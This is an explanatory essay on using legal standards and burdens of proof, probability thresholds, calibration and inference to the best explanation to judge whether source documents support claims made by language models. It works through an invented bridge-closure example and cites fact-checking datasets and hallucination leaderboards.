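# Legal Standards and Burdens of Proof as a Framework for Judging Whether Language Model Claims Are Supported

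## The problem of partly supported claims, and the legal concepts used to address it

Large language models are programs that produce text. People increasingly use them to answer questions from documents, for example to summarise a report or pull facts from a folder of letters. Anyone who wants to rely on such an answer has to decide whether the documents support it. Often they clearly do and sometimes they clearly don't, but there are also many statements that no document makes outright and that several documents together make more or less likely.

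Courts have long had to decide questions of this kind, because judges and juries must reach verdicts on evidence that is seldom complete. Legal rules set how strong the proof must be, which side has to supply it, and which side loses if it falls short. These rules can also be used to grade the claims of language models.

A *claim* here is a single checkable statement in a model's output. Its *source* is the document or set of documents used to check it. The *evaluator* is the person or model that decides whether the source supports the claim, that is, gives adequate reason to believe it.

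### How an evaluator checks an answer

The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims, find the passages that bear on each one, and label each claim. Splitting is needed because a single verdict on a whole answer hides small errors among correct sentences, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out. The system in that paper copies claims word for word because a model that rephrases a claim may silently correct it.

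Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, applied the procedure on a large scale. They had three families of language model write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A separate model then extracted up to ten claims from an article, each of which had to name its subject and make one checkable statement. The evidence came from Wikipedia or from 133 vetted websites. The search used only the subject's name, so the article's wording could not influence the results. The same model that extracted the claims then compared each one with the evidence and assigned it a label.

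How an evaluator splits an answer into claims affects the score. *Mycelium*, a survey of methods for detecting hallucinations (content that a model has made up), notes that the splitting rule determines the number of claims, and so the denominator of any percentage (Belikova and Rykov, 2026). Suppose a source confirms only the date in the sentence "The company, founded in 1990, doubled its sales last year". The sentence is one partly supported claim if left whole, but one supported claim and one unsupported claim if split in two. Splitting finely enough therefore eliminates some partly supported claims, but not those that depend on an inference.

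Support concerns only the relation between a claim and its source, so a supported claim can be false. Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithfulness to a source from factual accuracy, and either can occur without the other. If a report contains a misprinted figure, a summary that repeats it is fully supported but wrong. If a model summarizing a letter adds a correct birth date from memory that the letter never mentions, that claim is true but unsupported.

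Models add unsupported material often enough for this to matter in practice. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often models hallucinate when summarising articles from an unpublished collection. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper on a commercial fact-checker that performs as well as the best published ones, quotes the leaderboard's results from 22 October 2026. The latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, one from each company, had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. Newer models were not reliably better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for its older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four of the newest models.

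Those rates come from an automatic detector, not human readers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara, describes the detector and introduces a second method, which the company built because of limitations in existing detectors. The rates are more useful for comparing models under one rule than for predicting how often a careful person would object. They also require putting every summary in one of two categories, even when it draws a fair inference that the source doesn't state.

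### Why two labels are too few

Labeling claims only as "supported" or "unsupported" groups claims that a source contradicts with claims it doesn't address. Saeed and Razniewski report that, in articles by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4 percent of claims, refuted 1.2 percent and was insufficient to decide the other 30.5 percent. With only two labels, nearly a third of the claims would have been marked unsupported, and a reader could easily conclude that the model was wrong a third of the time, even though Wikipedia contradicted very few of its claims.

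The common remedy is a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *AMREx* (2024) describes FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims made by altering Wikipedia sentences, each labeled supported, refuted or not enough information. Other schemes use much the same categories under different names, such as the attributable, contradictory and extrapolatory labels that Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig mention in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026).

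Claims in real disputes can also have evidence on both sides. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, and included "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" as a fourth possible label. This label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), which reports on a competition built on the dataset, tells graders to treat evidence as "not enough" when it can neither support nor refute the claim, and as "conflicting" when some of it supports the claim and some refutes it.

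*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) discusses a claim in the dataset that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence generally refutes the claim for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear a tight-fitting N-95 mask for a long time. A further search would not settle the claim, because no evidence is missing. Evaluators have a practical reason to label such claims separately from those with too little evidence, which a further search might well settle. Xu found that a model with only three labels picked a side on more than 84 percent of the claims that the dataset marks as conflicting. A panel of three models that had a fourth label for conflicting evidence, and instructions that pressed them to use it, still picked a side on 18.7 percent.

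Conflicting claims make up only 6.3 percent of AVeriTeC's test set, but that figure is a poor measure of how common hard cases are. Fact-checkers tend to choose false claims, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded any claim their annotators still disagreed on after a second round.

None of the four labels fits a claim that the source supports only in part, but some schemes add one that does. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways of giving a model access to documents, counts a claim as supported if the cited passages state or unambiguously imply every factual element in it. It labels the claim "partial" if the passages support some elements but at least one other element goes beyond them.

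This works well for a claim with several elements, but less well for a claim with a single element that the evidence only makes likely or unlikely. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that 50 percent of some group was vaccinated by 1 February, when the evidence shows 33 percent on 31 January and no document gives a figure for 1 February. A rise of 17 points in a day is improbable, and the dataset lets annotators reason from that. But no list of labels can settle how improbable the rise must be before an evaluator may call the claim refuted. In a court, that would be a question about the standard of proof.

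### The legal concepts

A *standard of proof* fixes how strong the evidence must be before a court accepts a claim. The usual standard in American civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely true than not. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that try to predict violent crime, puts this at over 50 percent. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which the paper describes as substantially higher confidence without giving a figure. The Supreme Court applied these concepts in *Addington v. Texas*, a case about confinement to a mental hospital. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard in common-law countries, is higher still, and courts mostly decline to express it as a number.

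New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains that the *burden of proof* covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a question to deserve consideration. A party that doesn't meet this burden loses before anyone weighs its case against the other side's. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if both sides have produced evidence and the question is still open.

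Everyday usage blurs the distinction between the burden of proof and the standard of proof. Merriam-Webster's *burden of* defines the burden of persuasion as the responsibility of showing that a fact is "more probable than not", which builds one standard into the burden. FindLaw's *burden of proof* notes that people sometimes use both "burden of proof" and "burden of persuasion" to mean the standard of proof. The burden and the standard are separate, since two courts could demand equally strong proof and still disagree about which party must supply it.

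The burden of persuasion exists because a court has to decide. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain that a judge may not leave a case undecided because the matter is unclear. When the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, the burden of proof determines which party bears the consequences of the unproven fact. An evaluator of language models can instead abstain from a verdict for or against a claim, for example by labeling it "not enough information". It can also apply a *default verdict*, a label chosen in advance for every claim that the evidence does not settle.

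*Direct evidence* states the disputed fact, so only its reliability is in question. *Circumstantial evidence* proves some other fact, from which the court must infer the disputed one. The Ninth Circuit's *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, illustrates the difference with a wet sidewalk. Someone who wakes up to a wet sidewalk may infer that it rained in the night, but a garden hose left running would explain the water just as well. The hose is a *rival explanation*, another account of the same evidence under which the claim would be false. The law gives the two kinds of evidence equal standing. Either can prove any fact, and the jury decides how much weight each item deserves. An evaluator who followed this rule would not mark a claim down merely because the source implies it rather than states it.

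*Admissibility* concerns whether a court will receive an item of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* sets out three conditions for this in the Anglo-American tradition. The item must be relevant, which under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence means that it makes some fact more or less probable. That fact must matter to the case under the applicable law. Finally, no rule may exclude the item. Courts generally refuse hearsay, for instance, although people rely on it every day, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence that would waste time or prejudice a jury.

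*Weight* is how much a piece of evidence proves once the court has admitted it. *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a handout for a law course, gives the example of a jury that believes an eyewitness is lying. The jury may give the testimony no weight, even though it is admissible.

Fact-checking datasets have rules of both kinds under other names. Schlichtkrull and colleagues restricted their annotators to documents that predate the claim, and did not let them cite the fact-checking article itself. These are rules of admissibility, and they do not determine how far a permitted document supports the claim.

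### An invented example

Suppose a model reads three documents from a town's records and writes, "Storm damage closed the bridge." The first is a weather log that shows a storm on Monday night. The second is a notice that closes the bridge from Tuesday morning but gives no reason. The third is an engineer's note that records a cracked bearing, a part that supports the bridge's deck, but gives no cause or date for the crack. A fourth document, found later, is a maintenance schedule for the bridge that also lists Tuesday.

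The claim links a storm to some damage and the damage to a closure, but no document states either link. Splitting the sentence does not help, because the links are the part in doubt. The evaluator has to decide how to label the claim based on the first three documents, and whether the schedule should change that label.

### A framework in parts

No established benchmark grades partly supported claims by named legal standards, but different researchers have separately built parts of one. Two papers use graded standards that are not drawn from law. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and lets a grade go down but never up, so a conclusion cannot be graded higher than its weakest premise. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a claim backed by weaker evidence can be judged "supported" but never "verified", and only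 decisive evidence can refute a claim.

The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) also comes close to having a burden of persuasion. It uses the four labels of AVeriTeC and accepts "supported" only if the evaluating model finds at least one supporting passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more and reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. A verdict that fails any of its checks defaults to "not enough information", which puts the risk of weak evidence on whoever wants a definite answer.

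There are four main views of what evaluation should take from law. The first treats a standard of proof as a probability threshold. The evaluator estimates how likely the claim is, given the source, and accepts it if the estimate is above a chosen figure. The second is relative plausibility, which *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) contrasts with the threshold view. Under this theory, proof means comparing explanations, so "storm damage" has to account for the documents better than its rivals do, and no numbers are needed. The third view is that the burden of proof matters most. When a claim stays open, the evaluator asks who had to supply the missing evidence and which label applies without it. The fourth is that other frameworks describe support better than proof does. Examples are the seven support labels that Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose for legal claims in *Legal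 LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, and the distinctions that Sarkar and colleagues draw between quotation, paraphrase and kinds of inference.

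## The view that standards of proof are probability thresholds

The threshold view treats each legal standard as a minimum probability of support, which is the probability that the claim is true if the documents are accurate. Stricter standards require a higher probability.

This view belongs to legal probabilism, which uses probability theory to analyze evidence and verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the idea to Bernoulli in 1713 and lists Laplace, Kaplan, Kaye and DeKay among those who have interpreted the criminal standard as a probability threshold. Its illustrative figures are above 0.5 for preponderance of the evidence, 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and above 0.95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most legal scholars reject legal probabilism, though it gained support in the later twentieth century with the economic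 analysis of law.

Lee-Stronach (2023) argues in *Just Probabilities* that legal standards of proof reduce to probability thresholds. Many critics object that thresholds would let a court find someone liable on statistics alone. Lee-Stronach answers that the right probabilities depend on causal analysis as well as statistics. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) discusses Posner, who also interprets the standards as probabilities but does not want courts to teach juries the mathematics.

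### The case for thresholds

The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Lifchus* (1997) that even the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, does not require absolute certainty. If all the standards fall short of certainty and some are stricter than others, it is natural to place them on a single scale. Such a scale also explains how O.J. Simpson could be acquitted of murder and then lose a civil suit over the same killings.

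*Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) argues that all evidence is ultimately probabilistic. An eyewitness may be mistaken, and a fingerprint examiner may declare a false match. Similarly, an evaluator can misread a document that seems to state a claim outright. On this argument, direct and circumstantial evidence both leave some chance of error, which a probability measures.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* adds a mathematical argument based on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that if an evaluator rates plausibility with numbers and follows a few rules of consistency, the ratings can always be converted to probabilities. For example, the order in which the evidence arrives must not change the result, and the same evidence must not count twice. The theorem does not apply to someone who does not use numbers, but it makes it hard to defend a numerical support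 score that breaks the rules of probability.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The strongest argument for thresholds is that they explain why one standard should be stricter than another. An evaluator can accept an unsupported claim (a false acceptance) or reject a supported one (a false rejection). Let A be the harm from a false acceptance, R the harm from a false rejection, and p the probability that the claim is supported.

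Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Rejecting the claim is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × R. The evaluator should accept when accepting costs less:

(1 − p) × A < p × R

This rearranges to:

p > A / (A + R)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the first result to civil cases, where the two mistakes may be equally harmful, and the second to criminal cases, where many people consider convicting the innocent much worse than acquitting the guilty. Conversely, a threshold of 0.95 implies that a false acceptance is nineteen times as bad as a false rejection, and one of 0.75 to 0.8 implies that it is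 three to four times as bad.

The ratio of false rejections to false acceptances depends on how the probabilities are spread, so a threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee nine false rejections for every false acceptance. If an evaluator correctly gives 100 claims a probability of 0.85 each, it rejects them all, which produces about 85 false rejections and no false acceptances. A threshold of 0.5 minimizes the expected number of mistakes whatever the spread, so a stricter one allows more mistakes in total to avoid false acceptances, the more serious kind.

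The harm from each kind of error depends on how people will use the claim. Suppose a model reads a drug leaflet and writes that a patient may take two medicines together. A false acceptance could injure the patient, whereas a false rejection might lead to a call to a pharmacist. If the injury is 99 times as bad as the call, the threshold is 0.99. Suppose instead that a model reads some reviews and writes that a film is funny. Sitting through a dull film is about as bad as missing a good one, so a threshold of 0.5 is reasonable.

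Some medical claims, however, need only a low threshold. If the model writes that the leaflet warns against combining the medicines, wrongly accepting the claim leads to an unnecessary phone call, while wrongly rejecting it could lead to the injury. The threshold then falls to 0.01, and the evaluator should accept the claim on even slight evidence. A single medical answer could contain both kinds of claim.

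The relative weight given to false acceptances and false rejections can also determine which evaluator is better. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested two models on 495 human-labeled claims. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the other was Jev, a much cheaper commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text. Jev made 46 false acceptances and 54 false rejections, while Astra made 28 and 79. If both mistakes count equally, Jev does slightly better, with a total of 100 against 107. If a false acceptance counts nine times as much as a false rejection, Astra does much better, with a weighted total of 331 against 468.

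An evaluator that can abstain needs two probability thresholds. Suppose a false acceptance has a loss of 9, a false rejection has a loss of 1, and passing the claim to a person has a loss of 0.5. Accepting then has the lowest expected loss when the claim's probability is above about 0.94, rejecting has the lowest when it is below 0.5, and the evaluator should abstain in between.

### Whether evaluators supply usable probabilities

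This method needs calibrated probabilities. Scores are calibrated if about 90 percent of the claims that receive 0.9 are supported, and likewise for every other score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can mean several things, including the probabilities it assigns to words as it writes and the figure it states when asked. A model may be well calibrated on one of these but not the other.

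A common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group claims by score, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of supported claims, and average the gaps. An error of zero is perfect, and 0.1 means the scores are off by ten percentage points on average.

Do Rosario and Atef measured an error of 0.099 for Jev. Of the claims that Jev scored at about 0.05, 29 percent were supported. Its scores were too high between 0.92 and 0.98, a range that includes the 0.95 often suggested for the criminal standard. Jev was better at ranking claims. Given one supported and one unsupported claim, it scored the supported one higher about 87 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra gave no probabilities to test because its interface rejects requests for them.

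An evaluator could ask such a model to state a probability in words, but these stated probabilities have a mixed record. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two beat the human tester on a score that rewards accurate probabilities, but several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 62 percent, and it resolved 10 percent. It resolved three of the eight it had rated between 80 and 89 percent, though its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. Predicting one's own success in research is a different task from checking a document, so the error may not be the same size there.

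Stated confidence can also fail to follow the evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, evidence that conflicted with the correct solutions to math word problems. The model's average confidence was 88 percent, but it answered only 16.5 percent of the problems correctly.

A separate check against evidence is somewhat better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with an outside verifier's score, the share of checked claims that passed. On the same 958 items, the calibration error was 0.139 for stated confidence and 0.093 for the verifier. Counting the votes of several models is less promising. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when leading models from different companies chose the better of two answers, their errors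 had a correlation of 0.42. If nine out of ten models accept a claim, the probability that the claim is supported is not necessarily 90 percent, because the nine may have made the same mistake.

Researchers can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores on labeled examples. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, did this for individual claims. With GPT-4o, their method had an error of 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions, because the model gave high confidence to those misconceptions.

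A correction that works on one task may also fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 1,176 transfers between tasks with 13 evaluator models, most of them small. One standard correction, fitted on the old task, had a harm rate of 0.34 on the new one. A simpler correction, fitted on 16 labeled examples from the new task, had a harm rate of 0.09. The paper also proved that unlabeled examples from the new task cannot guarantee calibration there without further assumptions. An evaluator calibrated on news summaries would therefore need some labeled claims from town records before anyone relied on its scores for the bridge.

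Even good calibration on existing datasets would not quite meet the requirements of the threshold view. In the data that Do Rosario and Atef used, a claim counts as supported only if the document entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if the document is accurate. An inference that the documents make 80 percent likely fails that test, so a perfectly calibrated evaluator should score it near zero. Calibrating probabilities for inferences would require a dataset of claims that the documents left uncertain but that someone later confirmed or disproved.

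### The conjunction problem

Thresholds cause further difficulty when an answer contains several claims. Suppose it has ten independent claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being supported. Each claim passes a threshold of 0.8, but the probability that all ten are supported is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the whole answer fails even the preponderance standard. For the whole answer to reach 0.9, each claim would need a probability of about 0.99.

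In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen objected that legal probabilism conflicts with how courts treat cases that require proof of several facts. If a plaintiff must prove two independent facts and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability of both is only 0.49. Yet common-law courts arguably treat a party who has proved each fact as having proved the whole case. Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, explains that combining certain statements preserves certainty, but each uncertain statement added usually reduces it. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing, but there is no chance that they all lose.

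The figure of 0.35 assumes that the claims are independent, but claims in one answer often depend on the same passage. The probability for the whole answer is 0.9 if all ten claims succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one fails in every answer. In *People v. Collins*, a case about a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard and a mustache as if they were unrelated, and reached odds of 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

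*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* replies that there is no need to calculate the joint probability, because the law requires only that each claim meet the standard separately. This works when readers use the claims separately. Someone who looks up one date in a ten-claim biography is affected only by an error in that date. When losses from errors add up claim by claim, applying the threshold to each claim minimizes the total expected loss, even if the claims are not independent.

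The reply fails when one bad claim spoils the answer. A person following ten steps to wire a socket needs every step to be right, so the relevant probability is 0.35, the chance that all ten are right. The same applies to any label for a whole answer. Calling a ten-part answer "fully supported" is a claim that all ten parts hold, and that claim must also meet the standard.

The paper also argues that the paradox disappears if the evaluator compares odds. A probability of 0.7 is odds of 0.7 to 0.3, and multiplying the odds for two such claims gives 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favor. But this compares the chance that both claims hold, 0.49, with the chance that neither does, 0.09, and leaves out the 0.42 chance that exactly one holds. For ten claims at 0.9, the same method gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one, although there is a 65 percent chance that at least one claim fails.

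Legal probabilists have had a similar dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Cheng to compare the whole case with each alternative separately. In the example with two facts, the whole case has a probability of 0.49, which is higher than that of any single alternative (0.21, 0.21 and 0.09). Urbaniak objects that the alternatives together have a probability of 0.51. His comparison is the right one for a reader who needs the whole answer, because it doesn't matter to that reader which claim fails. Hedden and Colyvan suggest judging the whole case at once in light of all the evidence. This avoids carelessly multiplying the probabilities of the parts, but the whole can still be less probable than any of them.

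The conjunction problem also makes the result depend more on the evaluator's rule for splitting sentences. If a sentence has two independent parts, each with a probability of 0.92, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, the sentence fails if it is left whole, but both parts pass if the evaluator splits it.

### A framework that puts numbers on legal standards

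Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose numerical standards for the related problem of authenticating images, audio and video now that AI can fake them. Their framework combines a signed record of a file's origin, a hidden watermark, and a cryptographic proof of which model produced the file.

For military commanders, the thresholds are probabilities that the file is authentic. The framework requires 0.95 before an armed response in a populated area, 0.85 before one in an uninhabited area, and 0.70 before a reversible response without force. The threshold rises with the expected harm to civilians, which fits the argument that standards of proof should depend on the harm a wrong decision would do.

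For domestic courts, the framework requires a likelihood ratio of at least 10 to admit a file. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the file were authentic than if it were not. If a test passes 99 percent of authentic files and 1 percent of others, a pass has a ratio of 99.

A likelihood ratio of 10 measures the strength of the evidence, but the probability of the conclusion also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. If the file had a 50 percent chance of being authentic, a ratio of 10 raises that to 91 percent. The same ratio raises 10 percent to only 53 percent, and 1 percent to 9 percent. According to the table in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, getting from 10 percent to 90 percent takes a ratio of 81. A minimum of 10 may therefore be reasonable for admissibility, since the court weighs the evidence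 later, but it cannot serve as a standard of proof.

The framework's procedure also estimates the ratio indirectly. It combines the checks into a score between 0 and 1 and divides the score by one minus itself, so a ratio of 10 corresponds to a score of about 0.91. The result is a likelihood ratio only if the score is a calibrated probability and the file was equally likely beforehand to be authentic or not. The test results suggest that the computed ratio can differ widely from the true one. Under attacks designed to remove watermarks, the combined system detected 41.3 percent of files at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 413, yet the framework rates admissibility under those attacks as only "contestable". Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva describe their thresholds as proposed defaults that each authority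 should adjust.

The minimum of 10 is still a useful test for evaluators of language models. In the data from Do Rosario and Atef, GPT-6 Astra accepted about 73 percent of supported claims and 14 percent of unsupported ones, a ratio of 5.2. Jev's ratio was 3.5, so neither model's "supported" label would reach 10 on its own. Astra's "supported" label was right 88.6 percent of the time, but 60 percent of the claims in that sample were supported. If only 10 percent had been, the label would have been right about 37 percent of the time at the same ratio.

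### Grading the bridge claim

Suppose an evaluator reads the weather log, the closure notice and the engineer's note, and gives "Storm damage closed the bridge" a probability of 0.8. If the claim's two links are independent and equally probable, each has a probability of about 0.89.

The maintenance schedule then turns up with an entry for Tuesday. Suppose such an entry is three times as probable if something other than storm damage closed the bridge as it is if storm damage did. The odds in favor of the claim fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of about 0.57.

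| Standard | Threshold | Three documents (0.8) | With the schedule (0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | above 0.5 | Accept | Accept |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 0.75 to 0.8 | Accept at 0.75, but not above 0.8 | Do not accept |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | above 0.95 | Do not accept | Do not accept |

Based on the first three documents, an evaluator should accept the claim if a false acceptance is less than four times as bad as a false rejection. That evidence may be enough for a resident who wonders why the bridge is closed. An insurer deciding whether to pay for storm damage might require a probability of 0.9 and ask for more evidence.

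The 0.8 is the weak point, because nobody has a record of how often claims like this one prove correct. A careful evaluator might give a range, such as 0.7 to 0.85. The claim would still pass the preponderance standard and fail the criminal one, but the evaluator could not tell whether the evidence was clear and convincing.

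## The view that proof means ruling out rival explanations

Some legal theorists hold that evidence proves a claim when it fits the claim and leaves no reasonable rival explanation. An evaluator who cannot defend a probability of 0.8 for the bridge claim can still apply this test by asking what else might have closed the bridge.

### Comparing explanations

The best-known version of this view is relative plausibility. *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (Pardo and Allen, 2008) starts from a familiar kind of reasoning. If someone hears scratching in the wall, finds droppings and notices that some cheese is missing, they conclude that a mouse is in the house, because a mouse would explain all three.

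In this kind of inference, a person lists explanations that might account for the evidence and then chooses the best. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it is consistent and simple, agrees with background knowledge, and covers more facts of more kinds. It is worse if it needs special assumptions to make it fit. No formula combines these criteria. The list also includes only the explanations the person thinks of, so an evaluator that never thinks of planned maintenance will not compare it with storm damage.

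The best explanation also depends on the point in dispute. Suppose a necklace turns up in a maid's pocket. "The maid stole it" is a good explanation if everyone agrees that somebody stole the necklace, but a poor one if the owner may have given it to her, since a gift would also put it in her pocket. In the bridge example, the cracked bearing favors damage over planned work, but it does not distinguish storm damage from ordinary wear, because either could crack a bearing.

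An evaluator also has to group the rivals correctly. In an example from the legal scholar Dale Nance, a driver is liable if a traffic light was red, but not if it was green or yellow. The jury gives red a probability of 0.42, green 0.30 and yellow 0.28. Red is the most probable color, yet the driver is probably not liable. Nance offered this as an objection to relative plausibility. Pardo and Allen reply that green and yellow have the same legal result, so the jury should compare "red" with "green or yellow" and find for the driver. Storm damage could likewise be a better explanation than either wear or planned work, yet less likely than the two combined.

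### Standards of proof without numbers

Pardo and Allen restate each standard of proof as a comparison:

- **Preponderance of the evidence:** the best explanation favors the party with the burden of persuasion.
- **Clear and convincing evidence:** that party's explanation is clearly and convincingly more plausible than those on the other side.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** there is a plausible explanation consistent with guilt and none consistent with innocence.

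If the explanations are equally good or equally bad, the party with the burden of proof loses. The same happens when there is so little evidence that many explanations fit it equally well.

The criminal rule can require an acquittal even when guilt is the best explanation. Allen (2023), in *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, confirms that a defendant's plausible explanation creates a reasonable doubt even if the government's is more plausible. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this is no longer inference to the best explanation. Pardo and Allen agree, but answer that the criminal standard deliberately distributes errors in the defendant's favor. The threshold set by comparing the harms of each kind of error has the same purpose.

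These rules do not specify how much better an explanation must be to count as "clearly and convincingly" better. Pardo and Allen accept that this is vague but attribute the vagueness to the standards themselves, since attaching a percentage to a standard changes it without explaining it. They cite a survey of federal judges in New York, who put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 76 to 90 percent and mostly put clear and convincing evidence at 60 to 70 percent. Both ranges are lower than the figures philosophers usually give as illustrations.

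The Supreme Court of Nevada rejected a numerical version of the criminal standard of proof in *McCullough v. State* (1983). A man convicted of possessing drugs and stolen property argued that the trial judge had misinformed the jury about reasonable doubt. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the judge had illustrated the concept during jury selection on a scale from zero to ten, and the higher court treated this as reversible error. The court called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warned that putting a number on it could lower the prosecution's burden and would probably confuse jurors.

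The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 175.211* describes a reasonable doubt as one that would govern a person "in the more weighty affairs of life", and forbids courts from giving juries any other definition.

The ruling offers limited guidance for evaluating language models because it concerns what a judge may tell jurors. It does not show that a numerical rule would produce worse verdicts on thousands of routine claims. The court's warning about lowering the standard still applies, since an evaluator could choose a threshold such as 0.75, call it "beyond reasonable doubt", and accept claims that many courts would reject.

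### The proof paradoxes

The strongest reason for this view comes from cases where the evidence makes a claim probable but a verdict based on it seems unjust. L. Jonathan Cohen, who raised the conjunction problem, also devised one such case, the gatecrasher paradox. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organizer issued no tickets and sues one spectator at random. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, which meets the preponderance standard on the threshold view. The organizer could win against all thousand spectators with the same evidence, including the 499 who paid.

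The philosopher Martin Smith describes the real case behind the blue bus paradox in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She did not get a clear look at the bus, but Rapid Transit was the only company with a line on that street. The courts refused to hold the company liable. The state's highest court said that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favored her somewhat, but that this was not enough.

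In the philosophers' version, 90 percent of the buses in the area belong to the Blue-Bus company, and there are no witnesses. Most people think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, but they would accept the word of an eyewitness who saw a Blue-Bus bus. Few would rate an eyewitness as more than 90 percent reliable, so they are accepting the less probable case.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. Smith imagines a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a store that sold only one. If the police catch Joe with one of the televisions, the probability that he stole it is 0.99. That is higher than the figures usually given for the criminal standard, yet convicting him on the statistic alone seems wrong.

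### Normic support

Smith's solution is a further condition that he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if a case where the evidence is true and the claim is false would need more explanation than a case where both are true. If the eyewitness is wrong about the bus, there must be some reason, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. If the bus was one of the other 10 percent, no further explanation is needed. Likewise, the odds in a 100-ticket lottery do not normically support the claim that ticket 72 lost, because some ticket had to win.

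The condition applies to the evidence as a whole, so further evidence can remove the support. An eyewitness's testimony may no longer be enough if a second witness contradicts it. Smith proposes normic support as a necessary condition for a verdict against a defendant, and a court could also require a minimum probability. The court may need this second requirement because so many things can distort a memory that a claim can have normic support from testimony and still be fairly improbable.

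This condition explains why "this model is right 95 percent of the time" is weak evidence for any particular claim. If the model writes that a bridge closed on Tuesday and it did not, that may just be one of the model's usual errors. But if the town's closure notice for that bridge lists Tuesday and the bridge did not close that day, something must explain the mismatch, such as a misprint or a change of plan. The 95 percent figure also applies equally to every claim the model makes, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would accept them all, just as the rodeo organizer would win against every spectator.

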